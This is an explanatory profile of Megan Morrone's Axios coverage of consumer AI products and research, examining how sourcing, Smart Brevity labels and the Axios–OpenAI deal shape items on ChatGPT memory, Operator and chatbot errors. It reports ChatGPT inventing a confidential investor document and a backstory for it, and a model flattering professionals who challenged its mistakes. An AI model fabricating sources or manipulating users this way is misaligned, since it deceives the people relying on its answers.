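# Megan Morrone's Axios reporting on generative AI products and chatbots

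## Morrone's work at Axios and how its AI newsletter items are built

Megan Morrone is an American technology journalist. Since September 2023 she has been a technology editor at Axios, a US news company best known for its short newsletters. She edits and sometimes writes Axios AI+, the company's daily newsletter on artificial intelligence. Her own reporting is mostly about AI that ordinary people use, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and video generators.

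ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots, programs that answer typed or spoken requests in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, software that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. *Your AI guide*, a primer for Axios readers (Pandey, VandeHei and Allen, 2026), describes the model as the engine and the chatbot as the consumer product through which people use it. A company can put a new model behind a chatbot and keep the old name, so a test of ChatGPT from one summer may tell a reader little about ChatGPT the next. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. Pandey and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that models still hallucinate occasionally but are improving quickly.

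Morrone spent most of her career explaining technology to people who don't work in it. She was a producer and on-air contributor at the cable channel TechTV until 2003, wrote and edited for Microsoft for eleven years, mostly about consumer security, and co-hosted *Tech News Weekly* and *iOS Today* at the podcast network TWiT. She then ran Debugger, Medium's gadget and consumer technology publication, and edited the workplace section of the technology news site Protocol. *Axios hires Morrone as tech editor* (Roush, 2023) reported that she was on contract at the newsletter publisher Morning Brew when Axios hired her.

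In April 2026, Axios listed Morrone as its editor of technology, and the AI conference HumanX billed her as a tech editor focusing on the impacts of AI. An AI+ issue from around the end of June 2026 still closed with thanks to her. Other names appear at the top of the newsletter's autumn issues, but this is weak evidence that her job changed, since the people named there often don't edit the newsletter.

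### Who writes AI+

An issue runs roughly 1,100 to 1,400 words. A host greets the reader and gives the word count and reading time. The lead item follows under the heading "1 big thing", then a few shorter items, a list of links to other outlets' stories, and something light to finish. The last line thanks the editors and the copy editor.

Ina Fried, Axios' chief technology correspondent, usually hosts the newsletter, and Axios describes her as its author. Madison Mills has since joined her, and Allen (2026) calls Mills its co-author in *AI employees sound alarm*. Scott Rosenberg, Axios' managing editor for technology, oversees technology coverage in Silicon Valley and Washington. In one issue from early 2026, Mills wrote the closing piece while Fried travelled, with Morrone as editor.

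Hosting an issue, writing an item in it and editing the whole issue are separate jobs, and the same few people take turns doing them. Three issues from the summer of 2025 show how easily a reader could credit the wrong person.

The Axios newsletter of 26 June 2025 has an unsigned greeting and ends with thanks to Rosenberg and Morrone for editing. Its lead item, on Anthropic's research into emotional conversations with Claude, has no byline in the archived text. Morrone evidently worked on the issue, but the editing credit doesn't show what she changed or who reported the lead item. Only a byline on the web version, or a colleague's line such as "Axios' Megan Morrone writes", would establish who reported it.

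A week later Morrone was away, and Rosenberg (2025) told readers of *Axios AI+* that he was their only guide. But a colleague identified only as Ryan reported the lead item and commented on it in the first person. Ryan had asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, for background on Wealthfront, an investment company that had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. The reply included financial figures and attributed them to an internal investor presentation. When Ryan asked about the source, ChatGPT produced a backstory in which one of a small group of investors had shared the PDF, about 35 pages long, under a non-disclosure agreement.

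Axios could not verify that any such document existed. The figures differed significantly from published ones, and sources said that the two banks named as advisers in ChatGPT's reply were not advising on the listing. After further questioning, ChatGPT generated a retraction calling the account "pure conjecture". The original reply had mixed genuine figures from news reports with invented ones. The exchange is an example of hallucination, but one conversation with one model from mid-2025 can't show how often this happens. Anyone who relied on the greeting alone would wrongly credit the experiment to Rosenberg.

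Morrone and Rosenberg swapped roles for the 11 July issue, which opens with "It's me (Megan)" and closes by thanking Rosenberg for editing. The first-person remarks about ChatGPT's memory feature in the lead item can therefore safely be attributed to Morrone. Her authorship of the shorter items is less certain, since the one on Google's video tool refers only to "Axios" trying it out.

By the autumn of 2026, bylines on the web version had removed much of this guesswork. Mills greets readers in the 2 October issue, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), but Maria Curi has the byline on the lead item and Fried has the one on the second. Six days later, in *Longevity meets AI* (Fried and Mills, 2026), Fried greets readers and Mills has the lead. The archived 2025 issues lack such bylines, so their greetings and closing lines are important clues to authorship.

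### Smart Brevity, label by label

Axios calls its house format Smart Brevity. Paragraphs rarely go past two sentences, details go in bullets, and bold labels show the purpose of the sentence that follows. The book that sets out the method includes advice to keep headlines to six words and put the most important point first, according to a review in The New Republic.

"Why it matters" usually comes right after the opening and explains why the story is important. It is the writer's judgment, even where it reads like a finding. In the Wealthfront item, the writer generalises from one fabricated document to a significant risk for financial research "or anything else". The episode itself doesn't support that generalisation, though plenty of other evidence does.

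"Driving the news" introduces the event that makes the story timely. In Fried's item of 8 October 2026 on new Windows laptops, that is a launch event in San Francisco and a starting price of $2,599. "Between the lines" gives motive or context that the event alone would not reveal. In the laptop item, Fried uses it for Microsoft's sales argument that developers want more AI than their employers' budgets allow. Fried calls this a pitch, but a reader might expect the reporter's own interpretation in that section.

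"Yes, but" introduces a counterpoint. Curi uses it this way in the item on AI researchers' influence over their employers, where she follows several examples of that influence with the news that OpenAI had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. "The bottom line" gives the writer's main takeaway, which can be firmer than the story above it. Curi's opening leaves open whether researchers or executives do more to shape the national debate over AI, but the bottom line describes some researchers as "nearly as influential" as the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the three issues from summer 2025 uses "The bottom line", so it is optional.

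The order of the labels affects what readers of product news learn first. An item in the 26 June issue reports that running AI models on a phone instead of in a data centre cuts the power a query consumes by about 90%. That figure appears under "Why it matters", while the range behind it, 75% to 95% across six models, comes further down under "How it works". Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, did the study in partnership with Qualcomm, which makes the chips in the phones they tested. The first sentence mentions the partnership, but the item has no "Yes, but" label and doesn't cover whether the phone's answers were as good. A reader who stops after two sentences gets a round number, without the range, from a study whose partner has a stake in the result. The Claude item in the same issue also puts the encouraging result in its first sentence, and the researchers' warning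 that it is preliminary comes several labels later.

Writers using the format don't have to follow that order, though. Morrone's 11 July item on ChatGPT's memory opens with the worry, under "Why it matters", and puts OpenAI's assurance that users are in control near the end, under "Yes, but". The writer decides which claim to treat as the news and which as the qualification, and the labels make that decision look more mechanical than it is.

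The argument for writing this way is that readers have little attention to give. VandeHei (2025), in *Smart Brevity*, argues that people's minds are so scattered across phones, social media and podcasts that grabbing their attention is "virtually impossible". Jim VandeHei has a commercial interest in this claim as Axios' chief executive and the author of a book on the subject, but it is hard to dismiss. According to Axios' own research, people spend an average of 26 seconds on an article. Someone who leaves that soon will miss a point saved for the twentieth paragraph. Bold labels such as "Yes, but" also help people who read longer, because they make caveats easier to find than in a long paragraph.

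The newsletter Tedium (2022) objected that many of Axios' bullets have no "rhyme or reason", citing a story whose structure breaks down about halfway through. A piece in The New Republic complained that the hyperbole and labels such as "be smart" make the text impossible to skim, which would defeat its purpose. In about 2018, the Columbia Journalism Review recorded complaints that a longer version of the format had presented climate change as an issue with two sides. An Axios representative answered that people hold different views on such topics and that Axios pairs reported facts with analysis.

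Tedium's objection partly holds for AI+. The 26 June issue has an item on a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, in which 36% of 2,286 security and technology executives said that AI was outpacing their security capabilities. The "Yes, but" passage gives Accenture's own estimate that 90% of the companies lack the security standards they need. This makes the finding more alarming, but the passage gives no reason to doubt the survey and doesn't mention that Accenture sells security advice.

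In OpenAI's *How Axios uses AI to help deliver high-impact local journalism* (2026), Axios' chief operating officer, Allison Murphy, described the "Axiomizer", a version of ChatGPT that Axios set up for its reporters. They paste in a draft, and it suggests sharper headlines and clearer text for the "Why it matters" and "Between the lines" labels. Murphy was talking about Axios Local, the company's city newsletters, and did not mention AI+.

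### Axios' business with OpenAI

The Axiomizer grew out of a commercial relationship with OpenAI, which AI+ covers constantly. Axios and OpenAI announced a three-year deal on 15 January 2025. Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI would pay for new local newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and that ChatGPT would answer users' questions with attributed summaries and quotes from Axios stories, with links to them. In return, Axios could use OpenAI's technology. VandeHei (2025) added in *Axios, OpenAI go big in local* that all Axios staff now had the enterprise version of OpenAI's tools. OpenAI (2025) similarly described the deal as a content partnership plus funding for the four local newsletters.

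In early 2026 OpenAI announced an expansion of the partnership in *A Different Path on Local News*, a newsletter by Cohen, with nine more local newsletters to come that year and 43 communities in all. The fullest outside account, CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), counts thirteen newsletters with OpenAI start-up money. It also reports that OpenAI may train its models on Axios' free published coverage, a term that the January 2025 announcements left out. Neither company would tell CJR how much OpenAI pays, or whether Axios has given up the right to sue.

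Axios' leaders have said from the start that AI would not report stories. VandeHei went further in a staff memo dated 20 March 2026, placing the company's AI work "exclusively outside of the journalism itself" (Axios, 2026). Sixteen days earlier, OpenAI had published the interview in which Murphy said Axios Local used AI across the whole workflow, including story creation and editing. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless journalism is defined to exclude headlines and "Why it matters" lines.

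Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), a story about OpenAI's grants to other newsrooms, ends with a disclosure that describes Axios' own agreement with OpenAI and states that "Axios has editorial independence." VandeHei told CJR that the contract itself is "silent" on the matter because both sides took independence for granted.

Most stories about OpenAI do not carry the disclosure. According to CJR, Axios generally includes it only in stories about media deals, and an anonymous staff member said the lack of transparency had contributed to unease among reporters. Neither the 3 July nor the 11 July 2025 issue of AI+ mentions the deal, though both lead with ChatGPT. Curi's item of 2 October 2026, which is largely about OpenAI, does not mention it either. Someone who reads only AI+ could easily not know about the money, which readers would need to know about to judge for themselves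 whether the coverage is biased, as VandeHei thinks they can.

Missing disclosures are not evidence that Axios covers OpenAI leniently. CJR notes that Axios has kept reporting damaging allegations against the company, including ChatGPT's alleged role in teenagers' suicides, and the Wealthfront item ran less than six months into the deal. None of these accounts mentions Morrone, and nothing in them suggests the agreement has affected a story she wrote or edited.

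## Product launches: company claims, outside reviews and her own trials

On 11 July 2025 Morrone led an issue of Axios' *AI+* with ChatGPT's memory, a feature that carries information from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI had been extending it to more users, including free users. Morrone drew on statements from OpenAI staff, blog posts by two outside users and her own experience of the chatbot, so the item is useful for judging the value of each kind of evidence.

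### How ChatGPT's memory works

A language model has no record of earlier conversations. It works from what it learned in training and from its context, which is all the text it is given at that moment. A memory feature therefore has to save information and add it to the context later.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from mid-2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. The first version, from April 2024, saved short notes during a conversation, usually because the user had typed something like "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and picks out what looks useful without such a cue. Developer Simon Willison's *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), drawing on tests by Johann Rehberger, reported that ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary of a user's conversations and adds it to the context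 at the start of every new chat.

Morrone gives a simpler explanation, passing on an OpenAI manager's comparison of the first version to a notebook and adding that the 2025 version is more automatic. This is accurate but incomplete, and the web version of the item, Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), adds no further explanation. A reader who doesn't know about the summary will struggle to see why a request for a picture of a dog could bring up the user's home town, as happened to Willison.

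### Thirteen claims and four episodes

Thirteen claims in the item have an identifiable source, if each separate point counts once. Nine come from OpenAI:

- the notebook comparison
- the 2025 expansion
- a hypothetical user who is training for a marathon
- a story about vaccinations
- a 2024 assurance about sensitive information
- users' control over their memories
- the ways to delete a memory
- the unfinished version for businesses
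- the difference between business and consumer use

Two more points come from Morrone's own use of ChatGPT and two from outside users. Another reader might split the points differently, but most would still come from OpenAI.

The balance changes to two good results and two bad ones if one counts only the four occasions when ChatGPT's memory did something for a real person. OpenAI reports one of these, Morrone two and Willison one.

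OpenAI's is the most impressive of the four. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads the company's work on personalisation, described using ChatGPT to recommend vaccinations before a trip. A nurse suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended five, basing the extra one on lab results Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed the fifth was a good idea.

If the story is accurate, ChatGPT connected an old lab result with a new question at least once and made a suggestion that a nurse accepted. This is a real capability, and the kind that memory is meant to provide. But the story doesn't show that ChatGPT gives better travel advice than a nurse. Morrone doesn't report whether the nurse had seen the lab results, and she doesn't name the fifth vaccine. The person telling the story also runs the feature, and so had reason to pick a good example. One anecdote can't show how often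 ChatGPT recommends unnecessary vaccines to other people.

The story seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2024 assurance to Axios, which comes a few lines later, that it steered ChatGPT away from proactively remembering health details unless a user explicitly asked. Wadsworth Kaplan may have asked, but Morrone doesn't say. OpenAI has since moved further into medicine, and Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported a new health tab that accepts electronic medical records.

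Morrone had a smaller success with ChatGPT's memory. After she once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, ChatGPT remembered that she doesn't care for them. Its memory failed when she asked for a picture of her based on what it remembered. The picture showed her with a wedding ring, though she is no longer married.

One person's trial, like the Wealthfront conversation, shows that something can happen but not how often, and by itself it often can't show why. Morrone presents the ring as a fault of memory, and it may well be one, since OpenAI has conceded that saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect. The ring works as a warning, but it is weaker evidence about memory than it looks, because she doesn't say whether she had ever told ChatGPT that she was married, and an image generator might put rings on plenty of adults it has no information about. She could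 have checked her saved memories for a marriage, or requested several portraits with memory switched off and counted the rings, though a short newsletter item has little room for that.

It's also unclear whether OpenAI's newer system would have prevented the mistake. The company's main example of keeping memories current is a trip to Singapore, which ChatGPT now puts in the past tense once the trip is over. A marriage has no scheduled end date, so ChatGPT would need a later remark from the user to update the memory.

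### The outside users

Willison's case is better documented, and his original post gives more detail than Morrone's summary. He gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog, Cleo, and asked it to add a pelican costume. The costume was fine, but ChatGPT also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the California town where he lives. Morrone dates this to May, but Willison made the picture shortly after the April launch and published his post in May. She quotes ChatGPT's explanation that he had mentioned being there before, but ChatGPT first gave another reason, that the sign matched the "vibe and setting" of the photo.

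Neither reason deserves much trust, because a chatbot will produce a plausible account of its own behaviour whether or not the account is true. Willison's better evidence is the summary itself, which he got ChatGPT to print using a prompt another user had shared. The summary recorded that he was based in Half Moon Bay and had "a particular fondness for pelicans". It also listed his device, the age of his account and a rating of his recent messages, with 25% marked as good interactions and 7% as bad. Morrone reminds readers that AI services may store every prompt, but she leaves out Willison's printout, which went well beyond stored prompts.

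She also leaves out a complaint from Willison that applies to her own work. He was testing whether ChatGPT could guess where a photograph was taken, and had to rerun the whole experiment after realising that it could get his location from earlier chats. Any journalist who tests ChatGPT from a personal account has the same problem. With memory on, Morrone's results partly reflect her earlier chats, and a reader who types the same request may get something quite different.

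Morrone borrows the phrase "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty" from Eric Meyer. She writes that Facebook showed him a "Year in Review" video containing pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014), Meyer says instead that he had avoided making a review, and Facebook put an advertisement for one in his feed with a single picture of her. The discrepancy does little to weaken Morrone's argument. Meyer's point was that code which works for nearly everyone can still hurt the people its designers didn't think about, and he wanted Facebook to ask before showing anyone their year. His case is a good analogy for what a chatbot's memory might do to someone after a death or a separation, but it isn't evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

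### Do users have "full control"?

OpenAI's claim that users have full control over what ChatGPT remembers about them was the one that most needed checking. Samir Ahmed, its personalisation team leader, told Axios that users could delete any memory in the settings, delete the chat it came from, or tell ChatGPT what to remember and forget.

Under the old system, Willison could browse ChatGPT's notes and delete the unhelpful ones. He had written seven weeks earlier that the April update "removes that control completely". The only options he could find were to switch the feature off or archive individual chats so that they wouldn't influence later ones. Morrone quotes other parts of his post and mentions reduced control, but she omits that sentence, and Ahmed's assurance follows Willison's complaint and gets no reply. Ahmed's description fits the saved notes reasonably well, but it fits the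 background summary, which was the new part, much less well.

OpenAI's later changes support Willison, because the company would have had less reason to make them if users already had full control. In August 2025 it released memory confined to a single project, which he had asked for in his post. Its 2026 system has a page where users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has gathered about them.

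### Gemini's photo-to-video tool

The next item in the same issue, which Morrone may or may not have written, covers Veo 3, a Google video model that could now turn a still photo into a short film with sound.

Most of the item describes how the feature works. Subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans upload a photo to Gemini and describe the movement, noises and dialogue they want. After two to three minutes they get an eight-second clip at 720p, a fairly low resolution for modern screens. These are the most dependable facts in the item because any subscriber could check them in a few minutes. The only uncertain one is the wait, which could be Google's estimate or Axios' own timing.

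Axios spends two sentences on the trial. It found the feature "diverting" and thought the clips tended to fall into the uncanny valley, where an artificial person looks almost human and so makes viewers uneasy. It doesn't say how many clips it made, describe the photos or prompts, or identify a particular fault for another tester to look for. The wedding ring was also a single odd result, but a reader could at least try the same request.

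According to the item, this uneasiness isn't necessarily bad given the rise of deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings of real people. This is presumably because viewers can still spot a fake that looks slightly wrong. That protection lasts only until the tools improve, and a few lines later the item covers what happens then.

The Axios item reports Google's safety claims but mentions no test of them. Google said it had done extensive red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave, to "fix potential issues before they arise". It prohibits blood and gore, content that threatens child safety, and inaccuracies that cause real-world harm. Axios had the tool open and could have tried a harmless test of the safeguards, such as a photo of a politician with a line of invented dialogue.

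The Axios item on Veo 3 ends with two warnings. Better video tools will make it harder to tell real from fake, and even tools that never improve could flood the internet with "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-made content. The second warning is stronger because it depends on how many people can use such tools, and this launch had just increased that number. But both warnings would apply to almost any video generator.

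### Sora, and other launches without a confirmed byline

Axios had made OpenAI's own video generator, Sora, its lead story on 10 December 2024, and it returned to the competition between video tools on 3 January 2025. Morrone edited both issues, but there is no good evidence that she wrote either story, and the archived web versions have no bylines. The December issue, Axios' *AI+* (2024), closes with thanks to her and Rosenberg for editing, and the January issue with thanks to her alone. The stories' verdicts on Sora and its rivals therefore can't be attributed to her.

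OpenAI itself acknowledged in *Sora is here* (2024) that the product often generated unrealistic physics and struggled with complex actions over long durations. The post now opens with a notice that Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, less than seventeen months after its launch. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that OpenAI had sidelined some consumer projects to focus on a reorganisation. One was a video product less than a year old, probably the Sora app of autumn 2025. Launch stories about Sora are now only of historical interest, since the prices and limits in them are for a product nobody can use.

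Axios' *Microsoft bets on friendlier AI companion called Mico* (2025) also has no byline in its archived form, though its account of Microsoft's failed assistants would suit Morrone, a former Microsoft writer. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), an obvious follow-up to Morrone's item on memory, has no byline in its archived form either.

Her confirmed work from 2026 covers subjects other than product launches. In April, her Axios author page featured a story on AI and egg freezing and another on public fear of AI. Axios also credits "Meg Morrone" with an item in that year's Axios AM newsletter about chatbots' confident mistakes.

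### Operator, compared with OpenAI's announcement

Morrone also covered the launch of OpenAI's Operator, in a sharper report than the July items. OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for the web, on 23 January 2025. An agent is a program that carries out a task for the user instead of only answering questions. Axios published *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) a day later. The archived page has no byline, but the news aggregator Techmeme lists Morrone as the author. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), is still online, so readers can see what she kept, cut and added.

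Morrone describes Operator as opening its own browser, filling in forms and placing orders while the user watches. She reports that it was available only to American subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan, with wider access to follow. She quotes the company's promise that Operator would "help people save time on everyday tasks", then spends much of the piece disputing it.

She cut nearly everything about how Operator works. The underlying model looks at screenshots of a web page and uses a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, so it needs no special connection to the site. She also cut OpenAI's claim of record results on WebArena and WebVoyager, two standard sets of test tasks for using a browser, and an endorsement from the chief product officer of Instacart, which was working with OpenAI on Operator. Readers lose nothing without the endorsement. It is harder to judge whether she should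 have cut the benchmark claim. OpenAI's post gave no scores, but the claim was the post's only evidence that Operator could handle tasks that nobody had chosen for a demonstration.

Morrone also leaves out most of Operator's safeguards, which bear on her main argument. According to OpenAI, Operator would hand control back to the user for logins and payment details, ask for approval before submitting an order, decline banking transactions, and require close supervision on email and financial sites. Morrone writes that users may have to fill in passwords and make sure the agent "doesn't run wild with your credit card", but she doesn't mention that Operator was supposed to ask before buying anything. Including the safeguards would have made her worry about the credit card look weaker, but her doubts about saving time look stronger, because each stop takes up the user's time. Axios' *OpenAI's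 new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) had described the safeguards the day before, along with OpenAI's warning that Operator had trouble with slideshows and calendars.

Morrone added mostly judgement and history. In the launch video, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and three colleagues asked Operator to make dinner reservations, buy tickets and order groceries. Morrone pointed out that all the demos were of tasks that are already easy "without an AI agent — and even without AI". This is her best observation, and she didn't need to try the product to make it. Readers can check it against OpenAI's examples, which include restocking groceries, booking a campsite and ordering a personalised mug.

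Her claim that the time saved is "pretty minimal" is less well supported. She reports no timings and leaves out OpenAI's suggestion that people run several tasks at once, which would most likely save the most time. Testing the claim would require timing the same errands done by hand and with Operator, including the minutes spent supervising. Axios may have been able to do this, since the piece discloses at the end that the company had "limited beta usage of Operator for certain web tasks", but it reports no results from that use. The disclosure also omits the funding deal that Axios and OpenAI had announced nine days earlier.

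Morrone also named competitors, which OpenAI had not done in its post. Anthropic had released a similar feature in October 2024, and Google had followed in December with Project Mariner. The start-up Perplexity launched an Android assistant on the same day as Operator, and Morrone cited a TechCrunch test that found the assistant's shopping feature "slow and error-prone". She had no outside test of Operator and instead recalled Google Duplex, a 2018 tool for making reservations by phone that Google discontinued in 2022. Duplex fairly illustrates that a product can have a striking demo and still fail, but it is not evidence of how well Operator worked.

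On 17 July 2025 OpenAI built Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode" and announced that the standalone site would close. Morrone had noticed at Operator's launch that rival companies were aiming their agents more at productivity than at shopping. By June 2026 OpenAI's software-writing tool, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users, according to Fortune. Codex's growth suggests that the rivals had picked the better market, although it doesn't show whether Operator saved anyone time on grocery shopping.

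## Research and surveys: how people use chatbots and how often the bots are wrong

Morrone and her colleagues rely on research and surveys for evidence of how often something happens, and many of these come from companies with products to sell.

### Emotional conversations with Claude

On 26 June 2025 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude for emotional support, after first sharing it exclusively with Axios. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* opens with the finding that people who discuss emotional issues with Claude tend to grow more positive as they talk. Morrone probably wrote the article, since Techmeme (2025) listed a story of hers among its picks the next day, though without giving its headline.

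Anthropic calls these conversations affective use, meaning personal exchanges driven by emotional or psychological needs. The term covers career coaching, relationship advice, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) draws on about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts. Researchers removed those in which Claude was writing a story or a blog post, kept those their software classed as affective, and dropped any roleplay with fewer than four messages from the user. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, though Axios reports the figure as 0.5%.

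Anthropic sorted the conversations with a tool called Clio, which removes identifying details and groups similar conversations so that researchers see patterns rather than individual chats. To track mood, Anthropic rated users' messages on a five-step scale from -1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), then compared the first three messages with the last three in conversations that had at least six. The later messages were slightly more positive, though Axios leaves out the word "slightly".

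The rise may have little to do with how anyone felt. A user who describes a breakup and then moves on to flat-hunting will seem to improve because the problem came first. Anthropic mentions this possibility in a footnote, but Axios doesn't mention it. The comparison also leaves out anyone who gave up in frustration after four messages.

Axios reports most of the other limits. The researchers called the results preliminary, and one of them, Miles McCain, said they couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits. They didn't follow individual users over time, which makes emotional dependency hard to study, and they didn't look at extreme use or at chatbots that reinforce delusions. Those cases worry people most, so the "absence of clear negative spirals" that McCain found reassuring is mainly evidence about ordinary users. Physician-researcher Eric Topol told Axios that large, longer trials were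 needed.

Axios warns that chatbots make bad therapists because they are so eager to please, but it oddly leaves out the study's most relevant finding, that Claude resisted or challenged the user in less than 10% of supportive conversations. The figure is hard to interpret, since most requests for career advice give Claude nothing to resist, but Anthropic itself worried that it could mean "endless empathy".

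The word "became" in the Axios headline implies a change over time, which a single sample can't show. In TechCrunch, Iyer (2025) covered the same study under nearly the opposite headline, *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think*, and led with how rare these conversations were. His numbers are right, but the headline applies them to all AI when the study covered only Claude, and Anthropic had warned that services built for companionship might look very different. Ticong (2025), in *Emotional AI?*, made the strongest claim, that users often leave "feeling emotionally lighter", although Anthropic had measured only their words.

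The 2.9% is also a share of conversations, not people. Someone who asks Claude for help with forty work tasks and one breakup adds forty ordinary conversations and one affective one to the total. Surveys of people therefore produce much larger numbers. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 4,000 American adults for Elon University and The Washington Post. Newsday reported that 27% of Americans take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, a category that includes looking for entertainment.

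Company data from 2026 suggest that personal use has grown, at least on ChatGPT. OpenAI's "self-expression" category, which covers casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, more than doubled its share of messages between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9%. In April, Anthropic said about 6% of users came to Claude for "personal guidance," but most of them wanted help with health or careers. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 2.9%, because the two categories differ.

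The Elon researchers also asked 1,000 people who regularly used AI for emotional and social queries how it affected them. Half said that talking to AI made them feel better when stressed or upset. More than a third said chatbots agreed with them too much, and 15% said the bots made them feel less in touch with reality. People aren't always good judges of what helps them, but these answers are at least about the users themselves rather than the tone of their messages.

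Outsiders can now check some of Anthropic's work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside groups studied samples of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic paid for the analyses and reviewed every batch of results before sharing it, so the groups still depended on the company.

### The AI Fluency Index and Morrone's advice

In the 24 February 2026 issue of *Finish Line*, an Axios evening newsletter she hosted that night, Morrone (2026) based her advice on Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, which assesses how well people work with Claude. She called it a "stunning stat" that users tell Claude how they want it to interact with them in only 30% of conversations. She also reported that people question Claude's output less when it looks more polished.

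The 30% figure may not be low. Someone converting a recipe to grams has no need to set terms. Morrone recommends saving standing instructions in the chatbot's settings, and users who do so have little reason to repeat them in each chat. She doesn't say whether Anthropic counts saved instructions, so the figure may not include people who followed her advice.

Users may question polished answers less because good presentation makes people less careful, as Morrone assumes, or because those answers contain fewer mistakes. Telling these explanations apart would require checking the answers for errors, and she reports no such check.

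She gives three pieces of advice:

- Keep prompting. Treat the first response as a draft and push back, for instance with "You got that wrong. Try again".
- Be sceptical of polished answers. Check the facts, try the prompt in another chatbot, or tell the chatbot to fact-check itself and show its sources.
- Set the terms. Tell the chatbot to flag uncertainty or challenge your assumptions.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to like the first piece of advice, since it sells access to Claude and treats continued back-and-forth as the strongest marker of fluency. The advice is still reasonable for improving a draft, but it is much weaker as a way of catching errors, and some of the best evidence against that use comes from Morrone's later reporting.

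In May 2026 she described a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used flattery and other persuasion techniques, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* also mentions the opposite behaviour, in which a chatbot apologises and then makes another error. The article doesn't name the model in the study, and newer ones may behave better. But if a chatbot may defend a wrong answer or apologise for a right one, its reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether the answer is correct, so challenging it works best when the user already knows what is wrong. In the Wealthfront case, when asked about its source, ChatGPT invented a history of the document.

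Asking a chatbot the same question again, or asking a second chatbot, can catch some errors. A method published in Nature in 2024 puts the same question to a model several times and checks whether the answers differ in meaning. According to Time's *Scientists Find a New Way to Spot AI Hallucinations* (2024), it could tell correct answers from incorrect ones about 79% of the time. Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024) noted that the method detects only inconsistent errors and misses those a model repeats because its training data were wrong. Two chatbots trained on much of the same text can share such a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. If they disagree, at least one is wrong and the user should investigate.

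Sources are the most useful thing to ask a chatbot for, provided the user opens them. Chatbots have invented sources too, according to Gizmodo's *AI search engines invent sources for 60% of queries, study finds*, which covered an early test by Columbia University's Tow Center. The 60% figure is too old to describe current products. A link that leads nowhere, or to a page that doesn't support the claim, is still among the easiest errors for an ordinary user to spot.

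Morrone offers no evidence that a chatbot told to flag uncertainty will do so reliably. The instruction is easy to add, but an answer without a warning may still be wrong.

### Who is responsible for the errors?

Morrone ends her February advice with "It's not always them; it's you." This allows that chatbot makers may also be responsible, but all her recommendations are things for users to do.

AI companies control much of how often chatbots are wrong, because they can change how models are scored in training and testing, and users can't. Standard training and testing reward a model for guessing, according to OpenAI research listed beside an aggregator's summary of Morrone's May story. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying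 it doesn't know, so it should always guess. If the test instead took away a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 50% likely to be right.

The law may also hold makers more responsible for chatbot errors. Willison's *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"* (2026) includes a note on a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. In the passage he quotes, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that a company would be liable if human writers had made the same errors, and that excusing it for using AI would reward it for replacing them. Their argument is strong when a company publishes the summary itself, but it is less clear how far it applies to a long private conversation that the user has steered.

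By May, Morrone was putting more weight on the product, writing that the basic user experience still encourages people to assume polished answers are correct. She quoted Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, who calls chatbots "plausibility engines" because their makers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) had argued more bluntly that makers put speed and scale first, but Morrone's only confirmed part in it is an editing credit on the newsletter that carried it.

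Morrone's main claim in the May story is that AI tools may hallucinate less, but their remaining errors are harder to notice because they sound convincing. This is plausible, and it would explain why damaging mistakes can increase even as accuracy improves. People learn to check a chatbot that is wrong once in five answers, but many will stop checking if it is wrong only once in two hundred, and they will miss the error.

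But she gives no error rate and no measure of whether chatbots have become more confident. The occasion for her story is a Yale study of first-year medical students who revised their own clinical notes using AI-generated drafts. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, while the AI's versions often left out important details such as how long symptoms had lasted. That supports having a person review the notes, but leaving out a detail is different from confidently stating something false. A March 2026 paper fits her argument better. It found that service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

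The aggregator's version confirms Morrone's byline, but its headline, *AI tools produce fewer hallucinations but more confidently wrong answers, study warns*, attributes her argument to a study that doesn't exist. Morrone built the argument herself from several sources, and no researcher in her story reported the combined finding.

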